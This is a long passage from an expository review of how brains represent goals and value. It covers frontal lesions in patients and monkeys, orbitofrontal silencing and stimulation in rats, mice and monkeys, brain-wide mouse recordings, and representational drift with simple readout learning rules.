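Some people with frontal damage can say what they should be doing and still not do it. The psychologist John Duncan called this *goal neglect*. In a task he and his colleagues described in 1996, people watched pairs of letters and digits flash up side by side. They had to read out the letters on one side until a plus or minus sign showed which side to read next. Patients with frontal damage often ignored the sign, although they could repeat the instruction about it. So did some healthy people with low scores on tests of general reasoning. Bunge (2003) also describes patients who can state the right rule for a situation but have trouble applying it.

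These patients' brains must still hold the instruction in some form, so the damage affected the instruction's influence on behaviour without erasing it. This fits Miller and Cohen's theory, in which prefrontal bias signals give a goal its influence, and fits less well with the idea that the prefrontal cortex (PFC) is the only store of goals. However, damage is rarely complete, and remembering a sentence may not require the same representation as acting on it.

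Human injuries vary from patient to patient, whereas surgeons can remove the same area from several monkeys. Mark Buckley, Keiji Tanaka and colleagues did this with 14 macaques, as RIKEN's *The brains behind rule-guided behavior* (2009) describes (RIKEN is the Japanese institute where Tanaka worked). A monkey saw a picture and had to choose which of three others matched it, either in colour or in shape. Only the rewards revealed which rule was in force, and the rule changed without warning once the monkey was getting at least 85 percent of trials right. Lesions in different places had different effects:

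| Area removed | Effect on the monkeys |
|---|---|
| Around the principal sulcus, a groove in the lateral PFC | They had trouble keeping the current rule in mind |
| Orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) | They needed several correct trials in a row before adopting a new rule |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | They made more fast, wrong choices, as if ignoring the rule |
| Above the principal sulcus | No deficit |

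According to *Neuromodulation of Prefrontal Cortex in Non-Human Primates by Dopaminergic Receptors*, the monkeys with lesions around the principal sulcus did worse when the gap between trials was longer, as expected if the lesions impaired memory. *Dissociating Frontal Lobe Lesion Induced Deficits in Rule Value Learning*, a reanalysis of data from 18 monkeys, reports that none of the lesions impaired matching by colour or shape when the rule never switched. The animals could therefore still see and match the pictures.

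No one could have predicted these differences from the recordings in the lever task. Wallis and colleagues had found similar shares of rule-selective neurons in the dorsolateral PFC and the OFC during the delay. Two areas can evidently carry the same information and still contribute to behaviour in different ways.

The groups were small, with three or four monkeys per lesion. The surgeons also removed tissue by suction, which can cut nerve fibres that pass beneath an area to other regions. This matters particularly for the OFC. In 2013, Peter Rudebeck, Elisabeth Murray and colleagues used chemical lesions that kill cells but spare passing fibres. Monkeys with these OFC lesions could still adapt when the rewarded object changed, a skill that suction lesions had impaired, but they failed to avoid a food they had just eaten their fill of. Cut fibres may therefore explain some of the trouble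 that Buckley's monkeys had with new rules.

### Rats that choose without the orbitofrontal cortex

The OFC contains neurons that follow the value of offers, so one might expect silencing it to disturb choices between goods. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2017), in *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice*, tested this in rats using *optogenetics*, in which a virus makes neurons produce a light-sensitive protein. Light from an optical fibre then switches the neurons on or off, depending on the protein.

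The rats chose between amounts of flavoured food pellets, much as monkeys choose between juices. Symbols on two touchscreens showed the offers. A symbol's shape indicated the flavour, such as banana or bacon, and its number of segments indicated the number of pellets. The rats' exchange rates between flavours were stable and transitive, and ranged from 1:1 to more than 8:1.

Silencing the lateral OFC did not affect these choices. The inactivation did have an effect, because it disrupted another behaviour in which animals must take into account that a food has lost its appeal.

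Human imaging points to the medial side of the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), so the same laboratory tested that area next, in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018). Six rats chose between pellets of different flavours, with a light switched on to silence the area in half the trials. If the medial OFC represented the value of each flavour while other regions handled amounts, silencing it should have pushed the exchange rate between flavours toward one to one. The average rate was 1.65 with the light on or off, and the experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth. The choices did not become noisier either. Silencing the same area did disrupt the rats' behaviour in a task where each reward takes more work than the last.

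A reviewer, whose comments appear with *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, worried that because that check came late, the neurons might have contained more of the protein than they had during the choice sessions. But those sessions ran for about eight weeks, and light had no effect in the last third of them either.

### The opposite result in mice

Kuwabara and colleagues recorded value cells in the lateral orbital area of mice. They also silenced that area in seven mice that chose between water and sugar water. Silencing made the value of sugar water relative to water erratic, so that it might be much higher than usual in one session and much lower in another. Choices also became noisier in all seven animals.

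The mice seemed to fall back on simpler ways of choosing. In five of the seven, silencing strengthened biases toward one side. The previous choice also influenced most of the mice more, leading them to repeat it more often in some sessions and alternate in others. Shining the same light into three mice without the protein had no effect, so the light itself was not distracting the mice.

The virus had spread beyond its target, so Kuwabara and colleagues checked whether another area was responsible for the deficit. In the five mice injected with the virus, the deficit was larger when the virus had reached more of the lateral orbital area, and no other area showed this relationship. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only five mice and 12 areas. A better argument is that silencing reduced licking only slightly, and the sessions with less licking were not the ones with worse choices.

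### Changing the value of an offer with a current

Silencing an area can show that choices depend on it, but changing choices predictably gives more evidence of what the area's signals do. Stimulation could produce such a change if it excited only the cells for one juice. In the monkey OFC, the cells for two juices are intermingled, so a current excites both groups. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues worked around this using range adaptation in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (2020).

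An adapted cell fires at a rate of $r = r_0 + kV/R$, where $R$ is the range of values on offer. Suppose a weak current adds $\Delta r$ spikes per second. The cell would fire at the same rate without the current if the value were higher by

$$\Delta V = \frac{R}{k}\,\Delta r.$$

The same current should therefore add more value to the juice with the wider range. For example, suppose $k$ is 20 spikes per second and the current adds 2. If juice A ranges from 0 to 4 in value and juice B from 0 to 10, the current adds 0.4 to A and 1 to B. A monkey that was indifferent between an A and a B worth 3 each should now choose B, because the offers seem to be worth 3.4 and 4.

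As predicted, a current of 50 microamps shifted choices toward the juice with the wider range, over 97 sessions in two monkeys. Monkeys normally respond faster when the chosen offer is more valuable, and the current also made them respond faster. The direction of the bias also supports the view that the decision circuit corrects for range adaptation. If the circuit only compared firing rates, the same number of spikes added to both groups would cancel out. The bias appears only if the circuit gives each spike more weight when the range is wide.

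This is the best causal evidence that offer value cells influence choice. Like the recordings, however, it does not show that the cells encode value rather than amount, because a current that made the monkey choose as if there were more drops of B would produce the same bias.

Stronger currents had a different effect. In another experiment, Ballesta and colleagues showed the monkeys two offers in sequence and applied 100 microamps or more during one of them. The monkeys then tended to choose the other offer, as if the current had interfered with valuing the one on display. Current during the second offer also made choices more erratic. Since the monkeys could compare the offers only once the second appeared, this suggested that the current had disrupted the comparison.

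A strong current can also spread to fibres that connect other regions. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), therefore repeated the experiment with only 5 to 15 microamps. During the second offer, this weak current made choices noisier without changing the exchange rate or favouring either offer. It did not make choices noisier when applied during the first offer. It also did not affect response times, the rate of errors or the monkeys' tendency to repeat their choices. The researchers argue by elimination that the current disturbed the comparison of values, rather than the values themselves or the movement.

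The timing fits recordings in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki et al., 2019), where many orbitofrontal neurons encoded the difference in value between two options when the second appeared. But the argument by elimination is incomplete, because the monkey also has to recall the first offer to compare the two, and a current that interfered only with this memory could produce the same results.

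### New preferences and practised ones

Monkeys and mice thus seem to use the OFC when choosing. Rats seem able to choose without it, although two later experiments show conditions in which they need it.

In *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2019), 13 rats ate one of two familiar kinds of pellet before a choice session. After eating the kind they liked less, they wanted it less, but after eating their favourite, they usually wanted it even more. Their preferences shifted in these directions in 19 of 24 control sessions, but in only 10 of 23 sessions with the lateral orbitofrontal cortex silenced.

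With silencing, the rats' preferences still changed by similar amounts, but the direction no longer depended on what the rat had eaten and how much it liked that food. Gardner and colleagues found this pattern while examining why the effect of feeding varied so much, so it would be more convincing if a new experiment reproduced it. It is unlikely to be a statistical artefact of extreme preferences, though, because these tend to drift back toward the average, and the control rats' preferences moved away from it.

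Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues (2020), in *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference*, then asked whether rats need the OFC for any choice they have not practised. They distinguished two kinds of novelty:

1. *New amounts of a familiar pair*, such as three pellets of one flavour against six of another. Rats chose as consistently here as with practised amounts, and silencing the lateral OFC made no detectable difference. Silencing the medial OFC had an effect that just missed statistical significance.
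2. *New pairs of familiar pellets*. Even normal rats needed some practice, as their preferences shifted over roughly the first 44 trials. Silencing the lateral OFC made early choices noisier and left the preferences further from where they would settle. After two more days of experience with the pair, silencing no longer had any effect.

Gardner and colleagues conclude that the lateral OFC is necessary for adding new information to a rat's model of the available goods, but not for using that model afterwards. They reject two simpler explanations because a rat that had memorized a response to every combination of symbols should have struggled with new amounts, and a rat that looked up a stored value for each pellet should have handled new pairs immediately.

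The experiment rules out memorized combinations more clearly than it rules out a learned policy. A policy for choosing between banana and bacon could depend on the ratio of the amounts and so extend to new amounts, since three against six is the same ratio as one against two. It would not extend to banana and chocolate, and the rats did have to learn that pairing. Hayden and Niv propose this kind of direct policy learning. The early changes in preference are also some evidence against the view that each food has a fixed value on a single scale, although a rat could have such a scale and start with a poor estimate of a food's place on it.

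### Differences that remain

Training does not easily explain the result in mice. If rats stop needing the lateral OFC after a few days with a pair of foods, mice that had chosen between water and sugar water for many sessions should have stopped needing it too. Gardner and colleagues suggest that experience with many pairs matters, because it teaches an animal a more general map of goods. Nobody has yet tested this by training mice on many pairs or rats on one. The experiments also differed in other ways:

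| | Rats | Mice |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Up to eight kinds of pellet, in many pairs | Water and sugar water |
| How the animal learned what was on offer | Symbols on a screen | Odours, with concentration showing the amount |
| Method of silencing | Light directly inhibited excitatory neurons | Light excited inhibitory neurons, which shut down their neighbours |

Exciting inhibitory neurons often shuts down an area more completely. Perhaps the rats' remaining orbitofrontal activity was enough for easy, practised choices but not for new ones. The odours may matter too, because the OFC receives olfactory input, and a mouse that could not identify the offers would also choose erratically. Kuwabara and colleagues reversed the meaning of the odours in two other mice, so that a strong smell meant a small amount. Those mice chose normally, but the researchers did not silence the OFC in that test.

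These results conflict less with the monkey experiments than they seem to. Stimulation can show that orbitofrontal activity influences a choice, even if silencing shows that the choice can be made without it. A false signal from the OFC might mislead a decision circuit that could have used other inputs if there had been no signal. Ballesta's monkeys also chose between many pairs of juices, and the ranges varied from session to session, so their preferences may have been less settled than the rats'.

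The OFC's value signals might also matter more for learning than for choosing, as Miller, Botvinick and Brody argue in *Value Representations in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Drive Learning, not Choice*. That would fit Sripada's idea of a currency that operates in the learning phase. But it does not fully explain the results from the rats with new pairs, because the light was on only while they were choosing, not while they ate. The lateral OFC therefore made part of its contribution to their learning before the outcome arrived.

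### Inconsistent choices in people

In people, most of the causal evidence comes from damage to the ventromedial PFC (vmPFC), often together with nearby orbitofrontal tissue. In 2007, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah asked patients which of two foods, colours or famous people they preferred. The choices involved no risk or learning. Patients with vmPFC damage were more likely to prefer A to B and B to C, but then C to A. Patients with frontal damage elsewhere were about as consistent as healthy people.

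Nathalie Camille, Fellows and colleagues used a stricter test in 2011. People chose among bundles of chocolate bars and boxes of juice, and the available bundles changed as if prices had changed. Suppose someone makes these two choices:

| | Takes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| First menu | 2 bars and 3 boxes | 4 bars and 2 boxes |
| Second menu | 3 bars and 2 boxes | 2 bars and 4 boxes |

Neither choice looks odd alone, but the two contradict each other if more is always better. The bundle left on the first menu is better than the one taken on the second, since it has an extra bar. The bundle left on the second menu is likewise better than the one taken on the first. Together, these preferences imply that 2 bars and 3 boxes is better than itself, so no assignment of values to bundles could produce both choices. Patients with vmPFC damage made more of these contradictory combinations of choices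 than healthy people did.

These results show that the vmPFC, or fibres running through it, helps people choose consistently. Damage might add noise to a comparison of options on a common scale, or it might stop patients from keeping their attention on the same attributes from one choice to the next. Healthy people who use the priority heuristic can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Greater inconsistency after damage therefore does not prove that an undamaged brain uses a single scale. The patients could still state preferences, so some of the process survived.

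The medial OFC of rats seems to make no such contribution to practised choices. The areas may not correspond closely between rats and humans, and the tasks also differ. A patient comparing two celebrities has probably never made that choice before, whereas the rats had made theirs hundreds of times. If Gardner is right, that difference could matter, though his rats needed the lateral OFC, not the medial, for new pairs.

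### When an intervention changes nothing

If silencing an area leaves behaviour unchanged, the area may still contribute to that behaviour in an undisturbed brain. Other regions could make up for the loss. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that the medial PFC, part of the striatum and the mediodorsal thalamus also represent subjective value, and that manipulating any of them can alter decisions. If several circuits can each support a choice, silencing one at a time might reveal none of them. (Biologists call this *degeneracy* when the circuits differ in structure.)

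The method affects how likely such compensation is. After surgery, a monkey has weeks to recover and learn new ways to do a task. Inactivating a region with light for a second or two leaves almost no time for relearning, but another circuit that can already support the task could still take over. Gardner's null results therefore make it unlikely that rats need the OFC for practised choices, but they do not rule out that rats use it when it is working.

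An animal may also produce the same action through another process, such as habit. In *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003), normal rats stopped adjusting their lever pressing to the food's value only after extended training. Rats with lesions in the prelimbic area, part of the medial PFC, did not adjust it even after limited training. An experimenter who had only counted presses for a food the rats still wanted could easily have missed the lesion's effect, because habit was enough to keep them pressing.

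## Recordings across the whole brain

If an animal still chooses normally while one area is inactive, other areas may be producing the choice. Most recording experiments sample only a few regions that researchers already expected to matter, so they cannot show which other regions carry the same signals. Neuropixels probes, thin shafts with hundreds of recording sites each, have made it practical to survey most of a mouse's brain during a single task.

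### One task in twelve laboratories

The largest survey comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of research groups in Europe and the United States. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, all doing the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. The mouse got water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a wrong one. Some patches were faint, and on some trials no patch appeared, although one side still counted as correct.

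The probes reached 279 brain areas and picked up 621,733 units, many of which mixed the spikes of several cells. 75,708 units passed the checks for a single neuron, and the main analyses used 62,857 of these, from 201 areas.

| Signal | When the researchers measured it | How widespread it was |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch | First 100 ms after it appeared | 0.5% of neurons |
| Choice (left or right turn) | Last 100 ms before the wheel moved | 4% of neurons |
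| Reward or error | First 200 ms after the feedback | Decodable from nearly every region |
| Speed of the wheel | From 200 ms before the movement to 1 s after it began | Decodable from 163 of 201 regions |

The two percentages come from comparisons between trials that differed in only one respect, such as the mouse's choice. The decoders did not control for other differences between trials in this way. The mice chose correctly on about 81 percent of trials, so a decoder that detected only the choice would predict the side of the patch correctly about 81 percent of the time.

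Choice signals appeared in more regions than signals for the patch, but in fewer than reward or movement signals. They were strongest in the hindbrain, midbrain, thalamus and cerebellum, and weaker across much of the cortex. Decoders could still read the choice from prelimbic and orbital areas, but recordings from the prefrontal cortex alone would have missed the strongest signals.

The recordings don't rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems produces a given behaviour, though Meshulam and colleagues say they do. Activity before the wheel moves could be a copy of the motor command, sent to regions that play no part in the decision, even though it comes too early to be a sensation of the movement. Meshulam and colleagues mention this possibility, and cite experiments in which silencing regions with decision signals had little effect on behaviour.

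### Movement and arousal

The nearly universal reward signal also has a simpler explanation. Mice lick when they receive water but not when they hear the error noise. After rewards, activity in many regions rose and fell together about ten times a second, in time with the licking. Meshulam and colleagues therefore think that much of the signal reflects movement rather than the reward itself. They suggest recording the same licking in mice that are no longer thirsty, for whom the water should be less rewarding.

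Movement can also reveal an animal's choice before the animal reports it. In *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 50,000 neurons in mice that heard a tone, waited 1.2 seconds and then licked left or right. Video of the face and paws helped predict neural activity throughout the brain. It explained about 18 percent of the variation in activity in the medulla, a part of the brainstem that controls movements of the face and tongue, and about 10 percent in the midbrain.

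During the tone and the wait, many mice made small, untrained movements of the jaw, nose or paws. Given one trial that would end in a left lick and one that would end in a right lick, a classifier using only the video could tell which was which 66 percent of the time on average. In some sessions the video was no help in predicting the choice, while in others it predicted the choice well. A neuron that seems to encode a decision might therefore encode one of these movements instead.

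To separate the two, Wang and colleagues looked at trials where the mouse's movements on video pointed to one side but it correctly chose the other. Some neurons still followed the choice, while others followed the movement. Choice neurons outnumbered movement neurons by 4.8 to 1 in a frontal area that helps plan licking, 4.3 to 1 in the midbrain and 1.2 to 1 in the medulla. The filmed movements therefore cannot explain all of the brain's choice signals. However, the cameras did not capture the hind legs or the mouse's whole posture, so some of the remaining signals may still reflect movement.

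Arousal is harder to exclude because cameras don't record it directly. It matters less when comparing left and right choices, since a mouse should be about as alert before one as before the other. Equal alertness can't be assumed when comparing reward with error, or a thirsty mouse with a sated one. The signals most relevant to goals and value are therefore also the most open to the objection that they reflect arousal.

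### What the mice expected to see

Some of the International Brain Laboratory's data cover the time before a patch appeared. In each block of 20 to 100 trials, the patch appeared on one side 80 percent of the time, and the more likely side switched without warning between blocks. Mice learned to use this pattern, choosing the correct side 58.7 percent of the time even when no patch was visible.

In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) looked for this expectation in the half second or so before each patch. Mice cannot know which block they are in, so the researchers calculated what an ideal observer would estimate from the earlier trials and trained decoders to recover that estimate from neural activity.

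Slow drift in a recording can easily produce false positives from such a decoder. If a probe shifts gradually during a session, a neuron's apparent firing rate may rise just as the blocks happen to change from left to right. The researchers generated 1,000 imaginary sequences of trials for each session, by the same rules as the real one. The mouse had never experienced these sequences, so any success in decoding them had to come from drift or chance. They counted the expectation as present in a session only if decoding worked better for the real sequence than for 95 percent of the imaginary ones.

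By this test, 73 of 242 regions (30 percent) encoded the expectation, whereas only about 12 would pass a 5 percent threshold by chance. A stricter analysis, which added imaging of the cortical surface in six more mice and corrected for the number of regions tested, found 58 regions (24 percent). They included the primary visual cortex and the part of the thalamus that sends it input, the orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, and motor areas down to the brainstem. The median region was recorded in only six sessions, so the survey probably missed some regions that encode the expectation.

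The signal also predicted behaviour on trials without a patch, when mice were more likely to turn the wheel as they would for a right-hand patch if the decoded expectation favoured the right. Posture could explain part of this, because the researchers could decode the expectation from the mouse's body alone in 38 percent of the sessions with usable video. But neural activity still carried information about the expectation after they subtracted what the video could predict. They made a similar check for eye position in the early visual areas.

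It is less clear that the signal means the same thing in every region. The mice seemed to base their expectation on their own recent choices, with each choice counting a little over 80 percent as much as the one after it. A patch on a given side also always required the same turn of the wheel, so the decoded variable could be preparation for a movement in motor cortex and attention to one side of the screen in visual cortex. Findling and colleagues accept that others may prefer to call it preparation or attention, and argue that the signal's properties matter more than its label. The label does matter for the question of goals, because expecting something on the right is different from wanting it or preparing to turn towards it.

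### The value of a smell

*A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex* (Ottenheimer, Hjort and colleagues, 2023) examined value more directly, using odours that predicted how likely water was. The researchers recorded 5,332 neurons across 11 brain regions in five mice. Two odours always led to water, two led to it half the time and two never did. The mice licked more in anticipation when water was more likely, so the researchers first used a statistical model to separate each neuron's response to the odours from activity related to licking.

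A cell that encodes value should respond in proportion to the chance of water, and equally to both odours of each kind. It might fire 10 extra spikes per second for the certain odours, 5 for the uncertain ones and none for the rest. An experiment without the uncertain odours could not distinguish this cell from one that responded only to the two certain odours. For each neuron that responded to odours, the researchers tested how well this pattern and 152 alternatives fitted its activity. The value pattern was the best fit for 14 percent of these neurons, compared with less than 1 percent if the neurons had been spread evenly over all the patterns.

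These value cells appeared in every region, including olfactory and motor cortex, and were only slightly more common in the prefrontal cortex. Groups of value cells from different regions also predicted an odour's value about equally well, but this is less informative than it sounds because the researchers had selected the cells for fitting the value pattern. A minority of cells adjusted their response to an odour according to whether it had recently brought water, and these were more common in the prefrontal cortex.

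Ottenheimer and colleagues warn that the cells might encode motivation, salience or arousal instead of value. Removing the effect of licking does not rule this out, since a smell that predicts water may also make a thirsty mouse more alert. The experiment used only one kind of reward, so it also could not test for a common currency.

### Thirst as a broadcast

In the odour experiment, the mice wanted water throughout and only its probability changed. Allen, Chen and colleagues instead changed how much mice wanted water in *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics* (2019). The mice licked for water after one odour and got nothing after another. They had drunk enough after about 226 trials per session, and the researchers then presented the same odours for several dozen more trials. The researchers recorded 23,881 neurons in 34 brain regions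 of 21 mice over 87 sessions.

In thirsty mice, the water odour set off activity that began in olfactory areas within about 150 milliseconds and reached every recorded region within about 300. The first lick came at 860 milliseconds on average, so licking cannot explain the initial spread. In sated mice, the same odour produced only a brief response. Between trials, before any odour arrived, the firing rates of 35 percent of the neurons already depended on whether the mouse was thirsty or sated.

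The mice always went from thirsty to sated, so these changes might have come from tiredness or the passage of time. To test this, the researchers waited until the mice were sated, then used light to activate neurons in the hypothalamus that signal thirst. The mice started working for water again, and the responses of neurons across the brain returned to the pattern seen during thirst. This makes tiredness an unlikely explanation, although activating these neurons may also have made the mice more alert.

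It also shows how a widespread signal can have a small source. Suppose a few thousand cells fire at 20 spikes per second when a mouse is thirsty and at 5 when it is sated, and pass this signal on to 30 regions. A decoder could then detect thirst in all 30. Silencing the source would remove the signal everywhere, but silencing one region would leave it in the other 29. The decoders could give the same results if each region instead computed independently whether the body needed water, so a centralized representation could look like a collection of separate ones.

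Timing can help distinguish these arrangements, because a source should change before its targets. In the International Brain Laboratory's map, outside the auditory system and a few movement areas, most regions responded to feedback at roughly the same time, which Meshulam and colleagues take as a sign of a common broadcast. Findling and colleagues tested whether the signal for the mice's expectations in one region helped predict the later signal in another. They found more loops between regions than expected by chance, including feedback to the primary visual cortex. This fits a two-way exchange better than a one-way broadcast, but a third region that drives both regions can produce the same result.

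### One goal or several

The mice in the International Brain Laboratory's task wanted water on every trial, so their goal never changed, as with the monkeys in the lever task. Even a recording of every neuron during this task would not show how the brain distinguishes one goal from another. Allen and colleagues came closer, but they varied the strength of a single goal and did not compare it with a different one.

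*Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* describes recordings from the frontal cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus, hypothalamus and midbrain of mice that were both hungry and thirsty as they chose between food and water. Activity in some groups of neurons differed persistently depending on which the mouse chose, while activity in others differed only briefly. The persistent differences might reflect a lasting goal and the brief ones a passing action, although eating and drinking may also involve different movements and sensations.

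Finding out whether two needs share a code requires the cross-condition test. *Stereotyped goal-directed manifold dynamics in the insular cortex* reports a version of this test in the insular cortex, a region that receives signals about taste and the state of the body. A decoder trained on thirsty mice working for water identified the outcome of trials in hungry mice working for food with 67 percent accuracy, compared with 12 to 15 percent for guessing. The same procedure failed in visual areas. Part of the insular code therefore carried over between needs and between animals. But the decoder identified how a trial turned out, not what the mouse wanted. The mice also took both rewards by mouth, so the shared pattern may partly reflect licking and swallowing.

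## Neural codes that drift while behaviour stays stable

Most of the recordings described so far compare conditions within a session or pool different neurons from different days, so they can't show whether the neurons that signal a rule or a value today will still do so next month. In several brain regions, many neurons gradually change what they respond to while behaviour stays the same. This is called *representational drift*. For example, a mouse may run a familiar maze equally well in January and February, even though some of the cells that signal its location have changed.

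### Following the same cells for weeks

To detect drift, experimenters have to recognize the same neuron on different days. If they mistake one cell for another, it will look as if a cell has changed its response.

One way to track the same neurons across days is calcium imaging. The neurons contain a protein that glows when they are active, and researchers film the same patch of brain through a microscope each day. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex* (2017), Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues located the active cells separately on each day, matched them across days by their positions and neighbours, and checked the matches by eye.

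Electrodes can also follow a neuron, because its spikes have a characteristic shape at each recording site. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, cemented probes to the skulls of six mice and followed 379 neurons for 32 days. The median correlation between a neuron's spike shapes on the first and last days was 0.97, compared with 0.31 for different neurons on the same day.

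### A familiar maze and familiar smells

Driscoll's five mice ran down a virtual corridor that began with white or black walls. To get a reward, they had to turn left at the end if the walls had been white and right if they had been black. The mice already performed almost perfectly, and the researchers followed neurons in the animals' posterior parietal cortex for about a month.

On a given day, about 29 percent of active neurons distinguished the two kinds of trial, but only about 2 percent of these neurons did so on every day that the researchers could identify them. The 2 percent figure exaggerates the change, because even a perfectly stable cell with an 80 percent chance of passing the statistical test each day would have only about a 4 percent chance of passing it 15 days in a row. But chance failures would not make responses differ more between distant days than between neighbouring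 ones, and the real cells' responses matched less well the further apart the days were.

Driscoll and colleagues also modelled how each cell's activity depended on the mouse's position, its running and the type of trial. After about 20 days, most cells with a clear relationship to these variables had lost or changed it. Yet the population as a whole looked much the same each day, and a decoder trained afresh each day did about equally well throughout the month.

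The mice probably relied on this area. In other mice, silencing it reduced performance from about 85 percent correct to just above chance, even weeks after they had learned the task. (The silencing may have spread to neighbouring areas.)

Schoonover's mice had no task in the main experiment and simply smelled the same odours every eight days. The researchers measured how much of the variation in the neurons' responses on one day they could predict from the responses on another:

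| Days between recordings | Same day | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation predicted | 94% | 52% | 31% | 22% | 8% |

They also measured drift as the angle between two responses to the same odour, with each response written as a list of the population's firing rates. The angle is 0 degrees when the two lists have the same proportions and 90 degrees when they are completely uncorrelated. It grew by about one degree a day.

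Five mice also learned to fear an odour paired with a foot shock. They kept retreating from it throughout the experiment, although the neurons' responses to it drifted about as fast as their responses to neutral odours. However, Schoonover and colleagues didn't show that this behaviour depended on the olfactory cortex. The olfactory bulb, which processes odours earlier, has stable responses and also sends signals to other regions, so the mice may have recognized the odour without the drifting neurons.

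### Could changes in the surroundings explain drift?

A mouse never has exactly the same experience twice. The room may smell different, or the mouse may run faster or be less alert. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (2022) argues that changes in arousal and running can alter activity throughout the brain and so contribute to apparent drift.

*Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) studied drift in the hippocampus, where *place cells* fire when an animal is in a particular location. The researchers used virtual reality to control what mice sensed. According to IFLScience's *Memories of places drift in the brain*, only 164 (42 percent) of the 391 place cells found on the first day had the same preferred location on the fifth. Differences in the sensory environment or behaviour had no detectable effect on the rate of drift,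 but more excitable cells drifted less.

This makes uncontrolled sensory input an unlikely explanation for most of the drift, but virtual reality can't control a mouse's internal state in the same way. Schoonover and colleagues argue that variation in arousal would make responses fluctuate around an average, whereas the changes they saw accumulated. But a mouse that grew steadily calmer over a month could also show accumulating changes. Their better evidence comes from mice that smelled some odours every day. Responses to these familiar odours drifted by 0.4 degrees a day, while responses to unfamiliar odours drifted by 0.9 degrees in the same neurons and sessions. Neither a general change in arousal nor errors in tracking the cells would easily produce that difference.

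### How behaviour can survive drift

Suppose a downstream neuron adds up the activity of two others. If their firing rates drift from (3, 1) to (1, 3), the total is still 4. Activity can move anywhere along the line $r_1 + r_2 = 4$ without changing this readout. The directions of change that don't affect a readout make up its *null space*.

Large populations have many such directions. If a readout adds up the activity of 100 neurons, activity can change along 99 of the 100 independent directions without changing the sum. A random change of length 1 would typically shift activity by only about 0.1 along the remaining direction. As Driscoll and colleagues point out, most drift could therefore leave the readout nearly unaffected even if no mechanism steers it.

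A choice between left and right can also stay correct when drift changes the summed activity it depends on. Suppose two cells each fire 4 spikes per second more on left trials than on right ones, so their sum differs by 8. If one cell loses its preference, the sum still differs by 4 in the correct direction. If that cell instead reversed its preference, the difference would be zero. Cells in the parietal cortex often lost or gained a preference, but fewer than 5 percent reversed it. This helps explain why a decoder trained on one day could still identify the trial type better than chance on later days, though its accuracy declined.

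The brain could also rely on a minority of stable cells, but in Driscoll's mice the activity that mattered for the choice was probably not confined to them. The most stable cells were informative mainly near the final turn. For most of the trial, the least stable cells carried more information, even when the researchers tested a decoder several days after training it. Silencing the parietal cortex in the first half of the trial greatly impaired the mice, while silencing it in the second half had no significant effect.

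### When the readout needs correcting

Drift does not always stay in the null space. If the two neurons' activity changes from (3, 1) to (1, 2), their sum falls to 3, and the readout will be wrong unless its connections change. A simple learning rule can correct it. Let the output be $w_1r_1 + w_2r_2$, with both weights starting at 1, and change each weight by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(\text{target}-\text{output})\,r_i.$$

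The target is 4 and the output is 3, so the error is 1. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.2, the weights increase by 0.2 and 0.4, to 1.2 and 1.4. The output is now $1.2 \times 1 + 1.4 \times 2 = 4$. To update its weight, each connection needs only its own input and a shared error signal.

Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, examined how much correction the drift in Driscoll's data would require. They decoded the position, speed and view direction of four mice, which is harder than telling left trials from right ones. Decoders trained on one day did worse on days further away. A single decoder fitted to several days together did better than it would have if the neurons had drifted at random. It did slightly worse than decoders fitted to each day separately, so some of the drift fell outside the null space.

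When the researchers let the weights change by about 12 to 25 percent between sessions, decoding worked nearly as well as it did with the separate daily decoders. They consider this amount of change biologically feasible. They also showed that a rule like the one above could follow the drift.

These results may not apply to a real brain, for two reasons. Rule and colleagues fitted the multi-day decoder using data from all the days, but a brain cannot adjust today's connections to fit next week's activity. They also gave the learning rule the mouse's true position, speed or direction. A brain would need another source for the error signal, such as vision or a missing reward.

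How easily a readout can adjust to drift depends on how the changes are spread across cells. In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, Micou and O'Leary (2026) distinguish small changes spread over many cells from abrupt jumps in a few. If one cell out of 100 suddenly becomes inconsistent with the rest, a readout can give it less weight and use the others to relearn what its activity represents. If all 100 shift slightly, it is harder to tell which cells to discount. The drift they analysed in parietal and visual cortex did not fit a Gaussian random walk, in which many small, independent steps accumulate. In their model, an adaptive readout could use abrupt jumps to stay more accurate.

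### A stable pattern across changing neurons

A population can also preserve the relationships between its responses even when every neuron's response changes. For example, two neurons' firing, relative to their averages, might be (2, 0) before a left turn and (−2, 0) before a right turn. A month later, the values might be (0, 2) and (0, −2). The two responses are still 4 units apart, but the pattern has rotated by 90 degrees, and the second neuron now distinguishes the turns instead of the first.

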